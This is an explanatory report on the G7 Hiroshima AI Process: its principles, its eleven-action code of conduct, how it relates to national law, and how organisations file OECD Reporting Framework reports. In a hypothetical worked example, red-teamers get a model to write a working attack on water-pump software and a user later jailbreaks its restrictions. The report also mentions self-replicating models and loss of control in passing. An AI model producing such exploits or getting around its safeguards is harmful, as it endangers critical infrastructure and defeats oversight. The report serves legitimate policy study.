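# The G7 Hiroshima AI Process: its principles, code of conduct and company reporting

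## How the G7 set up the process and who supports it

The Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) is an initiative through which the G7 countries agree on voluntary international guidance for organisations that develop advanced artificial intelligence. It began at the G7 summit in Hiroshima, Japan, in May 2023. The G7, or Group of Seven, consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union also takes part, and a different country holds the presidency and hosts the meetings each year. The G7 built on the 2019 AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body in Paris that gathers data for its member governments and drafts policy standards.

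This report refers often to three HAIP documents. The Guiding Principles are a short statement of what responsible work on AI involves. The Code of Conduct sets out eleven actions for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. The Reporting Framework is an OECD questionnaire through which organisations publish how they apply the code. The G7 uses "advanced AI systems" to mean the most advanced systems, including foundation models (large models on which other companies can build many applications) and generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). A developer builds an AI model or application, and a deployer uses one in its own products or work, though many companies do both.

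### Why the leaders acted in May 2023

The leaders met about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Chatbots had made generative AI familiar to the public. Global Government Forum's *G7 leaders ‘take stock’ of AI amid calls for shared governance standards* reported that people feared for national security and public trust because chatbots produced convincing content so easily. Gulf Today's *G7 calls for responsible use of generative artificial intelligence* (2023) quoted the leaders' instruction to their ministers to set up a working group, with help from the OECD and the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), and hold discussions by the end of the year. The suggested topics were governance, copyright and other intellectual property, transparency, disinformation and foreign manipulation of information, and responsible use.

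Dawn (2023) reported that the leaders acknowledged their differences over how to regulate AI, although their digital ministers had agreed a month earlier that rules should be "risk-based", meaning stricter where the danger is greater. They could all accept a forum, and its guidance had to suit both governments that planned to legislate and those that did not.

### From a questionnaire to a policy framework

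The work started with a questionnaire about generative AI that the OECD sent to the G7 governments. The OECD published the answers in a report, *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which it described as a snapshot of the first half of 2023. The governments' main concerns included transparency, disinformation, intellectual property, privacy, fairness, and security and safety.

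The G7 (2023) digital and technology ministers met online on 7 September 2023, endorsed that report and committed to drafting guiding principles and a code of conduct. They listed ten possible principles for developers and noted that they were still considering copyright and data protection. The final list has an eleventh principle, which covers those two subjects. The ministers also agreed that each jurisdiction could implement the principles in its own way, through law, voluntary commitments or both.

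The G7 leaders welcomed the finished principles and code on 30 October 2023, two days before the United Kingdom opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley. They called on developers to commit to applying the code, promised to review both documents as the technology changed, and asked ministers for a wider package by the end of the year (G7, 2023).

That package is the Comprehensive Policy Framework, which the G7's digital ministers endorsed on 1 December 2023 (G7, 2023) and its leaders approved a few days later. Some accounts give an earlier date for the leaders' approval. *Hiroshima AI Process*, by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a civil society organisation that supports the process, gives 30 October in one passage but correctly gives December in its timeline. The framework has four parts.

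| Part | First appeared | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| OECD report on generative AI | September 2023 | Gives G7 governments a shared account of risks and opportunities to work from |
| Guiding Principles | October 2023 for developers, December 2023 for all AI actors | State in general terms what responsible conduct involves |
| Code of Conduct | October 2023 | Sets out actions for organisations that develop advanced AI systems |
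| Project-based cooperation | December 2023 | Tries out practical ideas, for instance against disinformation, with the OECD, GPAI and UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency |

The December version extended the eleven principles for developers to everyone who designs, deploys, provides or uses advanced AI, including people who use open-source systems, so far as each principle is relevant to their role. The ministers added a twelfth principle for all of these actors, about improving digital literacy and sharing information on new risks. The code of conduct remained a document for developers.

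The ministers also adopted a work plan. Most of what happened afterwards came from two of its tasks, which were to win support from governments outside the G7 and to propose "monitoring tools and mechanisms" to help organisations stay accountable for carrying out the code.

### Italy, Canada and France take over

Italy took up the second task during its 2024 presidency. After two days of talks in Verona and Trento that March, the industry, technology and digital ministers declared that they "remain committed to advancing" the outcomes of the process (Arab News Japan, *G-7 ministers vow to promote Hiroshima AI process*, 2024). In an annex to their declaration, quoted by CAIDP, they called for tools "for monitoring the application of the Code of Conduct" by organisations that commit to it voluntarily. The OECD ran a pilot with 20 organisations in 10 countries between July and September 2024,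 and the ministers discussed its findings at Cernobbio in October.

The Reporting Framework opened on 7 February 2025. Participation is voluntary, and organisations report on their own compliance with the code, which makes the framework milder than the word "monitoring" suggests. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications used an even stronger term in *国際動向報告（広島AIプロセス等）* (2025), where a slide on the Trento meeting describes an agreement to introduce a framework for supervising compliance.

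Canada tied the process to economic policy during its 2025 presidency. At Kananaskis in June, the leaders launched a roadmap for wider use of AI by businesses and planned to "leverage the outcomes of the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) to foster trust". The reasoning is that firms and customers will adopt AI more readily if they trust the companies that make it. The G7 industry and digital ministers took the same approach when they met in Montréal in December (G7, 2025). According to CAIDP, they credited the Reporting Framework with helping users to trust AI and asked the OECD to make the published reports easier to understand.

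In 2026, under France's G7 presidency, ministers supported the process more plainly than leaders did. The G7 (2026) digital ministers, who met in Paris on 29 May, commended version 2.0 of the Reporting Framework, which the OECD had just introduced. They noted that many more companies were taking part and recognised the framework as "a key multi-stakeholder platform" for bringing approaches to AI risk closer together. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, in its summary *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026), applied this phrase to the process as a whole, whereas the declaration applies it to the Reporting Framework.

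The leaders met at Evian from 15 to 17 June. In one paragraph of their *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (G7, 2026), they ask finance ministers, central bank governors and a G7 group of cyber experts to do further work on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. They do not mention the Hiroshima process. Because the statement is about the world economy, the omission is only weak evidence that they had lost interest in the process, but the statement does show that they were sending questions about frontier AI to other G7 bodies.

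The same thing happened on 20 October, when the digital ministers met online to discuss the security of frontier models. France, as chair, then issued a statement based on the Hiroshima process and the May declaration, according to the Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*. The statement listed the Reporting Framework among existing work the G7 could draw on, along with an international network for measuring advanced AI, the standards bodies and an OECD working party. The ministers also considered a new high-level group to coordinate the G7's several tracks on AI, but did not decide to create one. 春夏冬 thinks Japan gains when the G7 builds on existing work, because some of that work is a Japanese initiative. That seems fair, though a high-level group, if created, could just as well draw attention away from the Hiroshima process.

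Other initiatives were already under way. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in September 2026 that he had talked to his international counterparts about an organisation to tackle AI safety, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). On 9 November, governments, companies and civil society bodies signed a declaration in Paris, which the Prime Minister of Canada published as *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). It was not a G7 text, and of the six governments that signed that day, only Canada and France belong to the group. The signatories listed the Hiroshima process among the efforts that had "laid the groundwork" for cooperation. They went further than the G7 had by committing to safety standards overseen by national authorities, with independent evaluation by third parties. They also agreed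 to create a public repository of evaluation material, which could include protocols for red-teaming (testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm).

The United States holds the G7 presidency in 2027.

### The Friends Group and the Partners' Community

Japan did most of the work on the other task in the 2023 work plan, which was to gain support from outside the G7. In May 2024, it launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group at the OECD's ministerial council. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes the group in *AI Diplomacy* as a voluntary framework of countries and regions that endorse the spirit of the process. Members express that support, exchange information with each other and can take part in joint projects. The Japanese ministries list no other duties. Membership therefore does not show whether a country's law reflects the code or whether any company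 there has filed a report.

The Partners' Community is the equivalent of the Friends Group for organisations. Japan announced it on 28 February 2025, at the Friends Group's first meeting in person, with 16 founding members. They included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, several large Japanese companies, the OECD, the World Bank and SaferAI, a European nonprofit that works on AI risk management. *Results of the Friends Group Meeting*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, gives the community's aims as helping Friends Group governments put the process's ideas into practice and bringing more companies into the Reporting Framework. Joining is separate from committing to the code and from filing a report. The World Bank's membership, for example, is not based on developing advanced AI.

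Both groups have grown quickly. The Friends Group had 59 countries and regions in November 2025, 66 in March 2026 and 70 by August 2026. The Partners' Community went from its original 16 organisations to 38 in March 2026 and, by 春夏冬's count from the ministry's list, to 52 in October. Because joining requires so little, these figures measure diplomatic reach and are a poor guide to how many organisations follow the code.

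### The Tokyo meeting and its Action Plan

Attendance gives a somewhat better idea of how active the members are. The Friends Group held its second in-person meeting in Tokyo on 15 and 16 March 2026, with the OECD and the World Bank as co-hosts. Of the 66 members, 34 attended, nine of them at ministerial level, according to *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026) by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The Partners' Community had a higher turnout, with 32 of its 38 organisations attending. At the meeting, the OECD opened the pilot of its revised Reporting Framework, and the World Bank announced an AI Academy to train people in developing countries and elsewhere.

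The participants also produced an Action Plan for the coming year, which the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) divided between AI governance and the practical use of AI in society. Every item is voluntary. An annex describes what each member is contributing, which includes both new projects and work that members were doing anyway.

Some entries promise something specific:

- Thailand's foreign ministry undertook to host a workshop with the OECD, Japan and the United Kingdom. Participants would test a prototype of an OECD toolkit for governments that are writing AI policy, and Southeast Asian countries would comment on it.
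- SaferAI planned a workshop in the first half of 2026 on risk modelling, which means estimating how a frontier system could come to cause large-scale harm to society.
- Adobe proposed a seminar for the second half of the year on Content Credentials, a technical standard for attaching to a file a record of where it came from.
- Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea set out to compare the Reporting Framework with the way schools and accreditation bodies govern AI, and to publish a working paper in 2026.

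A reader can check at the end of the year whether these things happened, but much of the rest can't be checked in this way. Anthropic's entry describes its existing Transparency Hub, its safety policy and its reporting under the framework. Autodesk, which makes design software, cites the more than 40 "transparency cards" it has already published about AI features in its products, and the telecoms company KDDI cites a website on AI security that it already runs. These entries may be useful as examples, but the work they describe did not result from the Action Plan. The largest numbers in the annex come from the United Nations Development Programme, which plans to mobilise $10 billion and "unlock 40 million jobs" by 2035. Its entry does not connect those figures to the Hiroshima process.

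### Who does what

G7 leaders and ministers set the direction through the statements they negotiate under each presidency. Japan started the Friends Group, hosts the meetings in Tokyo, runs the HAIP website and publishes the membership lists. The OECD runs the Reporting Framework, which includes the questionnaire, the pilots and the site where the reports appear. The Friends Group and the Partners' Community spread the documents and organise projects around them, but the G7 has given neither group authority over the code.

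No body enforces the code, and a developer that ignores it, or commits to it and then falls short, faces no penalty under the process, although national law may separately require some of the same things. CAIDP, a member of the Partners' Community, regards this as the main weakness. In a statement to the G7 in June 2025, it welcomed the first company reports as "a meaningful step" but argued that governments should turn the principles into enforceable law because voluntary commitments cannot give the legal clarity needed to protect human rights. The G7 ministers had left that decision to each jurisdiction in September 2023, and their declaration of May 2026 contains no move to make the code binding.

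## Applying the principles and the code of conduct

A developer that wants to follow the Hiroshima process has two G7 texts to work from. The five-page *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* lists eleven aims and briefly explains each. The eight-page *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* repeats the eleven aims almost word for word and adds detail on how to pursue them. Under the first aim, for example, both texts recommend testing by the developer's own staff and by outsiders, but only the code lists the risks to test for.

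The principles are sometimes stricter than the code. Under the principles, developers should support "appropriate transparency of training datasets", whereas the code lists transparency among several measures they "could" take. The principles also warn against building systems in ways that "enable criminal misuse". The code uses "promote" instead of "enable", which is narrower because a model can help a fraudster without anyone having promoted fraud. The G7's ministers call the two texts complementary, so it makes sense to read them together.

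### What changed for other AI actors in December 2023

The October principles included a sentence applying them to "all AI actors, when and as applicable". In December, G7 ministers expanded that sentence into a separate text, *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors* (G7, 2023). They added "provision", meaning the supply of a system to others, to the activities that the principles cover. They also acknowledged that only developers can carry out some elements. The new text sets out the twelfth principle in full but gives only the headings of the other eleven, referring readers to the October version for the explanations.

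A hospital that buys a chatbot, for instance, can't protect the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone would need in order to copy it). But it can watch for errors, tell patients that they are talking to a machine and train its staff. The code gives the hospital little help with this because it is written for developers. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Toolkit for small- and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) deploying artificial intelligence (AI)* adapts the Hiroshima documents for smaller firms in this position.

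The G7 numbers the code's actions but does not group them. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025) sorts them by subject into risk management, stakeholder engagement, and ethical and societal considerations. This report uses its own grouping, which follows the order in which an organisation planning a release would meet the actions. The grouping is approximate because the G7 wants developers to apply the actions throughout a system's life.

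### Before release: risk testing, security and data (actions 1, 6 and 11)

Action 1 is the longest. Developers should test a system at several points, especially before release, in secure environments and by a combination of methods such as red-teaming. They should then reduce the risks they find, keep technical documentation up to date and try to make their datasets, processes and decisions traceable. The G7 names seven areas of risk:

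- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, such as a model that makes it easier for non-state groups to develop weapons
- offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, which can also be useful for defence
- risks to health and safety, including control of physical systems and interference with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
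- risks to society, individuals and communities, such as discrimination and breaches of privacy law
- threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation
- chain reactions, in which one event does considerable damage to an entire city, field of activity or community.

Action 6 covers security. Developers should keep model weights in a secure environment with limited access, assess their cybersecurity risks and run a programme to detect threats from insiders. They should also review their defences regularly and have a process for managing vulnerabilities.

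Under action 11, the G7 encourages developers to limit harmful bias by managing the quality of their training data, and to protect privacy and intellectual property, including copyrighted material. Possible measures include testing whether a system reveals confidential data. The code does not settle whether a developer needs a licence to train on copyrighted work, which depends on the law that applies to that developer.

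### At release: public reporting and content provenance (actions 3 and 7)

Action 3 asks for a transparency report on every significant new release. The report should include, for example:

- details of evaluations for risks to safety, security, society and human rights
- what the system can do, and any limitations that affect where people should use it
- an assessment of its effects on safety and society, such as bias, discrimination and threats to privacy
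- the results of red-teaming done to decide whether the system was ready to leave development.

Deployers and users should be able to understand the report well enough to interpret the system's output and use it properly.

Action 7 concerns provenance, or information about where content came from. Where technically feasible, developers should attach data that identifies the service or model behind a piece of content, though not the user. They should also try to provide tools that let people check whether content came from their system. The G7 also encourages labels or disclaimers that tell people when they are dealing with an AI system.

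### After release: vulnerabilities, misuse and incidents (actions 2 and 4)

Under action 2, developers should monitor a released system for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse, and address any they find. The G7 suggests rewarding outsiders for reporting weaknesses, through bounties, contests or prizes, and encourages developers to keep records of reported incidents.

Under Action 4, developers should share evaluation reports, information on dangerous capabilities, and information on attempts to get around safeguards with other companies, governments, civil society and academics, as appropriate. They should also set up or join arrangements for developing shared standards and good practice. The G7 did not name a body to receive incident reports or say how serious an incident must be before a developer should share it.

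### Standing duties: governance, research, global challenges and standards (actions 5, 8, 9 and 10)

Under Action 5, a developer should adopt and publish policies for governing AI and managing risk, update them regularly and train staff in their duties. Action 8 covers research on safety, security and social risks, including the protection of children and vulnerable groups, as well as investment in tools to reduce those risks. It also mentions environmental and climate impacts.

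In action 9, the G7 asks developers to prioritize systems that help with the world's greatest challenges, such as climate change, health and education, and to support digital literacy. This is hard to assess because it concerns a company's choice of products, and almost any company can point to a suitable project. In action 10, the G7 encourages work on international technical standards, such as those for watermarking, testing and cybersecurity.

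### A worked example

Suppose a company has trained a model that can write software and operate other programs, and plans to start selling access to it in a month.

The company reviews the seven risks and decides that offensive cyber capability matters most. It hires an outside firm for two weeks of red-teaming. The testers get the model to find a previously unknown flaw in software that controls water pumps and to write a working attack. Under action 1, the company should now reduce the risk. It could train the model to refuse such requests, offer the full version only to vetted security firms, or delay the release. The code sets no capability level at which a release must wait, so the company has to choose for itself. It records the tests, the results, the decision and the reasons. Meanwhile, it restricts access to the weights and tests whether the model repeats personal data from its training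 set.

For the release, the company writes a transparency report that describes the cyber tests and explains that the model makes more mistakes in less common programming languages. It leaves out the attack itself because publishing it would help criminals. That seems a sensible reading of action 3, but the company also has to decide how much else to leave out. It then concludes that a watermark in computer code would not survive ordinary editing. Action 7 allows for this with the words "where technically feasible", and the company should record its reasons.

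Three weeks later, a user finds a prompt that gets around the restrictions and claims a bounty. The company fixes the problem and logs it under action 2. Under action 4, it considers whether and when to warn its competitors and the national cybersecurity agency, but the code gives it no deadline.

The standing duties should be in place by then. The company's published policy names the person who can block a release, and its staff know whom to tell about a problem. The company sets its own budget for safety research and chooses which standards groups to join.

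A competitor with the same test results could release its model with much lighter restrictions, publish a far shorter report and still claim to have followed the code.

### How much the wording demands

The code uses "must" only once, to say that states must respect their obligations under human rights law. It uses weaker verbs for organisations. The G7 did not define these verbs, so the last column of this table gives their ordinary meaning.

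| Wording | Examples | Ordinary meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "commit" | Pay attention to the seven risks (1); invest in safety research and tools (8) | A promise by any organisation that endorses the code |
| "should" | Publish transparency reports (3); limit access to model weights (6) | An expectation, so an organisation that departs from it ought to explain why |
| "encouraged" | Consider ways for outsiders to report flaws (2); contribute to standards (10); safeguard copyright (11) | Good practice that an organisation may decline |

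Whether an action uses "commit" or "should" matters less than what it requires organisations to do. In action 1, organisations "commit to devote attention" to the listed risks "as appropriate", which sounds firm but requires little. Action 3 uses "should", but it calls for a document that an outsider can look for and read. An assessor will usually learn more by asking what a developer has produced than by counting its commitments.

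The clause on unacceptable systems has a similar weakness. It says organisations "should not develop or deploy" advanced systems in ways that damage democratic values, do serious harm to people or communities, help terrorists, promote crime or create "substantial risks" to safety, security or human rights. The G7 did not say what makes a risk substantial or who decides, and the clause names no type of system that developers may never build. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, prohibits certain systems outright.

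The code's scope is also vague, because the G7 did not say how advanced a system has to be to be covered. Habuka and Socol de la Osa point out that the test could depend on the computing power used in training, the size and quality of the dataset, or the kinds of input and output a model handles. The code also has no deadlines for reports or fixes, and no penalties for a developer that ignores it.

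### The arguments over flexibility

Flexibility made it easier for governments with different plans to agree on one text. Callegari and Alaamer (2025), writing for the World Economic Forum, regard this flexibility as the main strength of the process because it allows the framework to connect national systems that differ widely. Habuka and Socol de la Osa think the G7 probably avoided a rigid definition of advanced AI so that the code could adapt as the technology changed. A threshold set in 2023 might well be obsolete by now.

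Another argument for voluntary rules is that they attract participants. Tech Policy Press' *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7* concedes that the Reporting Framework is imperfect but argues that no other transparency initiative has matched its structure and its support from states and companies, especially the United States and its leading developers.

Habuka and Socol de la Osa, who are broadly sympathetic to the code, conclude that its "lack of specificity currently limits its practical utility". A company cannot learn from the code whether its testing is sufficient. The G7 presented the text as something to follow "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed" rules, which justifies the lack of detail only to the extent that governments are making progress on those rules. Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress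 on Global AI Governance*, observed that the leaders at Kananaskis hardly discussed the governance of leading AI models.

The case for flexibility is strongest for testing methods, which change quickly, and much weaker for reporting. The G7 could have set a date or minimum content for transparency reports without fixing any technical threshold. Signatories of the Paris declaration that the Prime Minister of Canada published in November 2026 moved in this direction by agreeing to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format, so that readers can compare them.

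### How the code relates to binding law

The code creates no legal duties, and following it does not excuse an organisation from any law, but it can still have legal effects. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, legal scholars in Japan, explain that companies may follow voluntary codes because they expect regulation, that contracts can refer to these codes, and that courts may consider them when deciding who is liable for harm. For example, a bank's contract could require its AI supplier to follow action 2, and the supplier would then breach the contract if it failed to monitor the system. The scholars describe voluntary codes in general and do not report a court ruling that relied on this one.

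Governments can also build the code into their own rules, by referring to it or adopting similar content. To see how well it would fit, Habuka and Socol de la Osa compared it with one text from each of five G7 jurisdictions. They found a "high degree of interoperability", meaning the texts are compatible enough for a company to work with several at once. But four of the five texts were voluntary: Canada's code for generative AI, Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, the UK's guidance on frontier AI safety and the commitments that US companies made to the White House. The Japanese guidelines reproduce the G7's list, so they would be expected to agree with the code. The US commitments have no equivalent of action 11 on data.

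The AI Act was the only binding law in the comparison. These are some of the provisions that the two scholars matched to the code:

| Action | Related provisions of the EU AI Act |
|---|---|
| 1. Risk testing | Article 55: evaluation of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| 2. Vulnerabilities and misuse | Article 72: monitoring after a system reaches the market |
| 3. Public reporting | Articles 11, 13 and 53: technical documentation and information for deployers |
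| 4. Sharing information | Article 73: reporting of serious incidents |
| 5. Governance | Article 9: risk management for high-risk systems |
| 6. Security | Article 15: cybersecurity of high-risk systems |
| 7. Content provenance | Article 50: marking of AI output |
| 11. Data | Articles 10 and 53: data governance and copyright |

A match in this table means that the subjects are similar, but the duties may differ. Several of the articles apply to systems the EU classes as high-risk, while the Hiroshima code applies to the most advanced systems, and a system can be in one group but not the other. A company can use its work under the code as a starting point for complying with the act, but it still has to check each article.

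The code may also have influenced the act. Members of the European Parliament who helped draft the act told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, that the code had directly inspired some sections. CSIS's *Advancing the Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct* gives the transparency rules as an example. The European Commission had proposed the act in 2021, so the code could only have influenced later changes to the draft.

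#### Proposals for a second version

Habuka and Socol de la Osa first set out their ideas for a revised code in CSIS's *Shaping Global AI Governance* in 2024. Some of their ideas would keep the code voluntary and make it easier to use. These include a glossary, a fuller list of risks, a way to classify systems by their potential for harm, and standard formats for transparency and incident reports. The revised code would also refer developers to existing standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI, and extend to deployers and users.

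Other proposals would need far more from governments. Certifying high-risk systems requires a certifier. The two scholars also want better remedies for people whom AI harms, and suggest that G7 members discuss shifting the burden of proof in such cases, which would mean changing national law. The classification of systems and the standard formats look like the most useful first steps, because the code already has a reasonable list of risks but no way to tell how serious each one is.

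#### Changes in national law since 2024

Some of the laws and plans in their comparison have since changed. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which they had hoped could turn the code's principles into enforceable rules, lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. President Trump revoked the US executive order on AI the same month. In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose models that gives developers a more detailed guide to their duties under the AI Act than the Hiroshima code can.

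Japan started the Hiroshima process but has not made the eleven actions compulsory at home. In 2024, its governing party proposed binding measures for developers of powerful models, including vulnerability checks by third parties. But the AI Promotion Act, which took full effect on 1 September 2025, contains only basic principles and a general framework, according to CSIS's *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action*. When the government advises companies under the act, it will avoid imposing heavy burdens or demanding too much information.

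Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority are among those planning to analyse how the Reporting Framework relates to national frameworks, according to the Japanese ministry's *「広島AIプロセス・フレンズグループ アクションプラン2026」の概要*.

### Whether the G7 has revised the code

The G7 calls the code a "living document", but the version in use still appears to be the one from October 2023, which is the version in CAIDP's collection of the process's documents. The G7's digital ministers praised a revision in their May 2026 declaration, published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, but it was a revision of the Reporting Framework, not the code.

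National policy has moved faster. Japan's government drafted changes to its AI Basic Plan in June 2026, about six months after adopting it, because the technology was advancing rapidly. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* reported that the draft highlights cyberattacks and was written with models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind.

The code's list of seven risks still covers much of what worries governments, including cyberattacks and weapons. It does not mention loss of control, where an AI system acts in ways its operators did not intend and can't stop. The closest item is about models that copy themselves or train other models. A developer that tests only for the listed risks would miss loss of control. By October 2026, the chair's statement from the G7 digital ministers' meeting had referred to unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control,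 as 春夏冬 reported.

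## Preparing and filing a report with the OECD

The current version of the Reporting Framework is 2.0, which the OECD introduced on 28 May 2026. Version 1 is still relevant to older reports, and some of its rules probably still apply.

### How the OECD designed the questionnaire

After the G7 ministers asked for monitoring tools in March 2024, the OECD drafted questions with the help of a task force. The OECD paper *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* lists the task force's 17 members. Most were companies the questions were meant for, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The others included a German AI research centre, France's national testing laboratory and SaferAI. Developers therefore helped write the questions about their own conduct. This is common for a voluntary scheme, but it is relevant to judging how demanding the questions are.

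The pilot of the draft ran from 19 July to 6 September 2024. The OECD's page for the pilot, *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct*, and the ministers' statement of October 2024, in the archive of the G7 Research Group, both give 19 July as the starting date. The G7 Italian Presidency's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) and CAIDP's timeline give 9 July, which is probably a typing error.

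The pilot form went through the code one action at a time and printed the full text of action 1 three times. According to the OECD's *Towards a Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process Code of Conduct Reporting Framework* (2024), 14 of the 20 participants wanted repetitive questions merged. Twelve asked for clearer instructions, including word limits and examples, and nine wanted explanations of terms such as "unreasonable risks" and "significant incidents". Some participants wanted the option of releasing only aggregate results, and four worried about disclosing confidential information.

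The G7 settled the final text of the questionnaire in December 2024. It replaced the eleven blocks of questions with seven subject areas, which removed some of the repetition. But it set no word limits, and organisations had to publish their answers in full. The first question still left each organisation to decide what counted as an unreasonable risk.

### Version 1: 39 questions and few instructions

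When version 1 opened in February 2025, the OECD asked for the first reports by 15 April, as it explained in *How the G7's new AI reporting framework could shape the future*. Organisations could file at any time after that.

The form had 39 questions, two to eight in each area. A few needed only a yes or no, but most called for written answers. There was no page limit or set structure, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study for two Washington policy organisations. An organisation could write about a single model, the whole company or a mixture of the two.

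Some questions made vague answers likely. One item in the first area combined three questions about risk metrics, channels for reporting incidents and rewards for people who disclose problems. An organisation could write at length about one and barely mention the others. Bogen and colleagues also found that questions of the form "Does your organization do X?" tended to produce general replies, such as that a company had a privacy policy.

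### Version 2.0: what changed

The OECD tested the revised form with organisations from seven countries before the launch. It kept the seven areas but rewrote the questions. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* contains 31 numbered questions:

| Area | Questions | Actions in the code | Examples of subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 1–6 | 1, 4, 6, 10 | Thresholds for severe risks, testing, reports from outsiders |
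| Risk management and information security | 7–14 | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 | Data quality, copyright, privacy, cybersecurity, AI agents |
| Transparency reporting | 15–20 | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 | Public documentation, sources of training data |
| Governance and incident management | 21–25 | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 | Who is accountable, staff training, incident records |
| Content authentication and provenance | 26–27 | 7, 10 | Telling users that they are dealing with AI, watermarks |
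| Safety research and societal risks | 28–29 | 1, 7, 8 | Research programmes, environmental effects |
| Human and global interests | 30–31 | 9 | Digital literacy, projects for public benefit |

The form is not as much shorter as the drop from 39 questions to 31 suggests, because the numbered questions have more than 40 lettered follow-ups. Many of these apply only to organisations that gave a particular answer earlier. Letting organisations answer much of the form by ticking boxes saves them more work than the cut in questions does.

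#### Three roles on one form

Organisations now say whether they are model developers, application developers or deployers, and can choose more than one role. All three roles use the same form, with icons showing which roles the OECD recommends each question for. The OECD recommends 30 questions for model developers, 30 for application developers and 22 for deployers. It recommends the question about the sources of training data, for example, only for model developers. The nine questions it does not recommend for deployers all include a "not applicable" option.

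#### Help for smaller firms

Small firms benefit most from the boxes and the shorter list for deployers. They can also say that a supplier handles certain cybersecurity tasks under contract, as is often the case when a firm rents its model from a larger company. A firm with no formal thresholds for severe risk can describe how it makes decisions instead. The OECD also invites organisations to estimate the staff time and money they spend on compliance. If enough of them do, later applicants will have a better idea of how much of each they will need.

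#### AI agents

Version 2.0 also covers agentic AI, meaning systems that can plan, use tools and act with little supervision. In question 14, organisations state whether they develop or deploy such systems and, if so, how they control them. They can select limits on what an agent may do, human approval or interruption, monitoring, and logs of its actions, or state that they have no such controls yet. Other questions cover risks from several agents interacting, emergency controls after release, and whether users learn that a system is acting on their behalf, for example by making a purchase.

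#### Links to tools and other commitments

Most questions have a field where an organisation can list the tools or metrics it uses. It can pick entries from the OECD.AI Catalogue of Tools and Metrics for Trustworthy AI, an online directory, or propose new ones. This could make answers more precise, since a named test is easier to look up than a claim of "rigorous evaluation".

Some questions come from outside the Hiroshima code. The OECD took question 20, on publishing statistics about how people use AI, from commitments that AI companies made in New Delhi, so answering "no" to it does not mean that an organisation has departed from the code.

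Some of the copyright options describe ordinary safeguards, such as respecting a website's request not to use its content for training. Another option, to "engage in AI training that comprises a non-consumptive use of any underlying data", is closer to a legal argument that training is lawful than to a protective measure, so a company should consult its lawyers before selecting it.

### Filing a report, step by step

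#### Check eligibility

Under version 1, according to the OECD's answers to frequently asked questions, an organisation could report only if it was based in a jurisdiction that was a member of the OECD or GPAI, or that adhered to the OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, which contains the 2019 AI Principles. Bogen and colleagues counted 13 Friends Group countries that met none of these conditions, so companies based there could not report, even though their governments could endorse the Hiroshima process.

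Version 2.0 does not appear to have changed this. In its launch announcement, the OECD (2026) promised wider participation by small firms and organisations in different roles, but did not mention new countries. Every country on its list of published reports in late November 2026 would have met the old conditions. The figure of 13 dates from January 2026 and may have changed, because the Friends Group has grown since then. A company in a country that meets none of the conditions should ask the OECD before it starts drafting.

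#### Choose the role and scope

For reporting, the OECD defines advanced AI broadly to include machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A company can therefore take part without having built a frontier model.

A bank that builds a customer service app on another firm's model and also uses the app in its branches would tick both "application developer" and "deployer". It should explain which products its answers cover, because the form has no separate field for this. Question 15 lets an organisation tick any information that it publishes for "any of your AI products", so a tick may apply to only one product.

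#### Draft the answers

The OECD provides a Word copy of the form for colleagues to work on, but accepts reports only through its website. Organisations can save an unfinished report and return to it, whereas participants in the 2024 pilot had to submit everything in one session.

On its page for the version 2.0 pilot, the OECD estimated that the form would take three to four hours, depending on internal coordination and how easily staff could find the information. It gave the same estimate for version 1, so the figure doesn't show that the new form is quicker. A large company will probably need longer, because the questions involve its security, legal, product and senior management teams.

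Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications published a guide in June 2026 that explains the purpose of each question and what an answer typically includes. It is useful for preparing a report, but it follows the version 1 questions, so filers need to match its advice to the new form.

Organisations should leave out confidential, proprietary and personal information, and make clear which measures are in use and which are planned. Bogen and colleagues recommend answering in the form itself and briefly explaining what any link contains, since the linked page may change or disappear.

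#### Submit, publish and update

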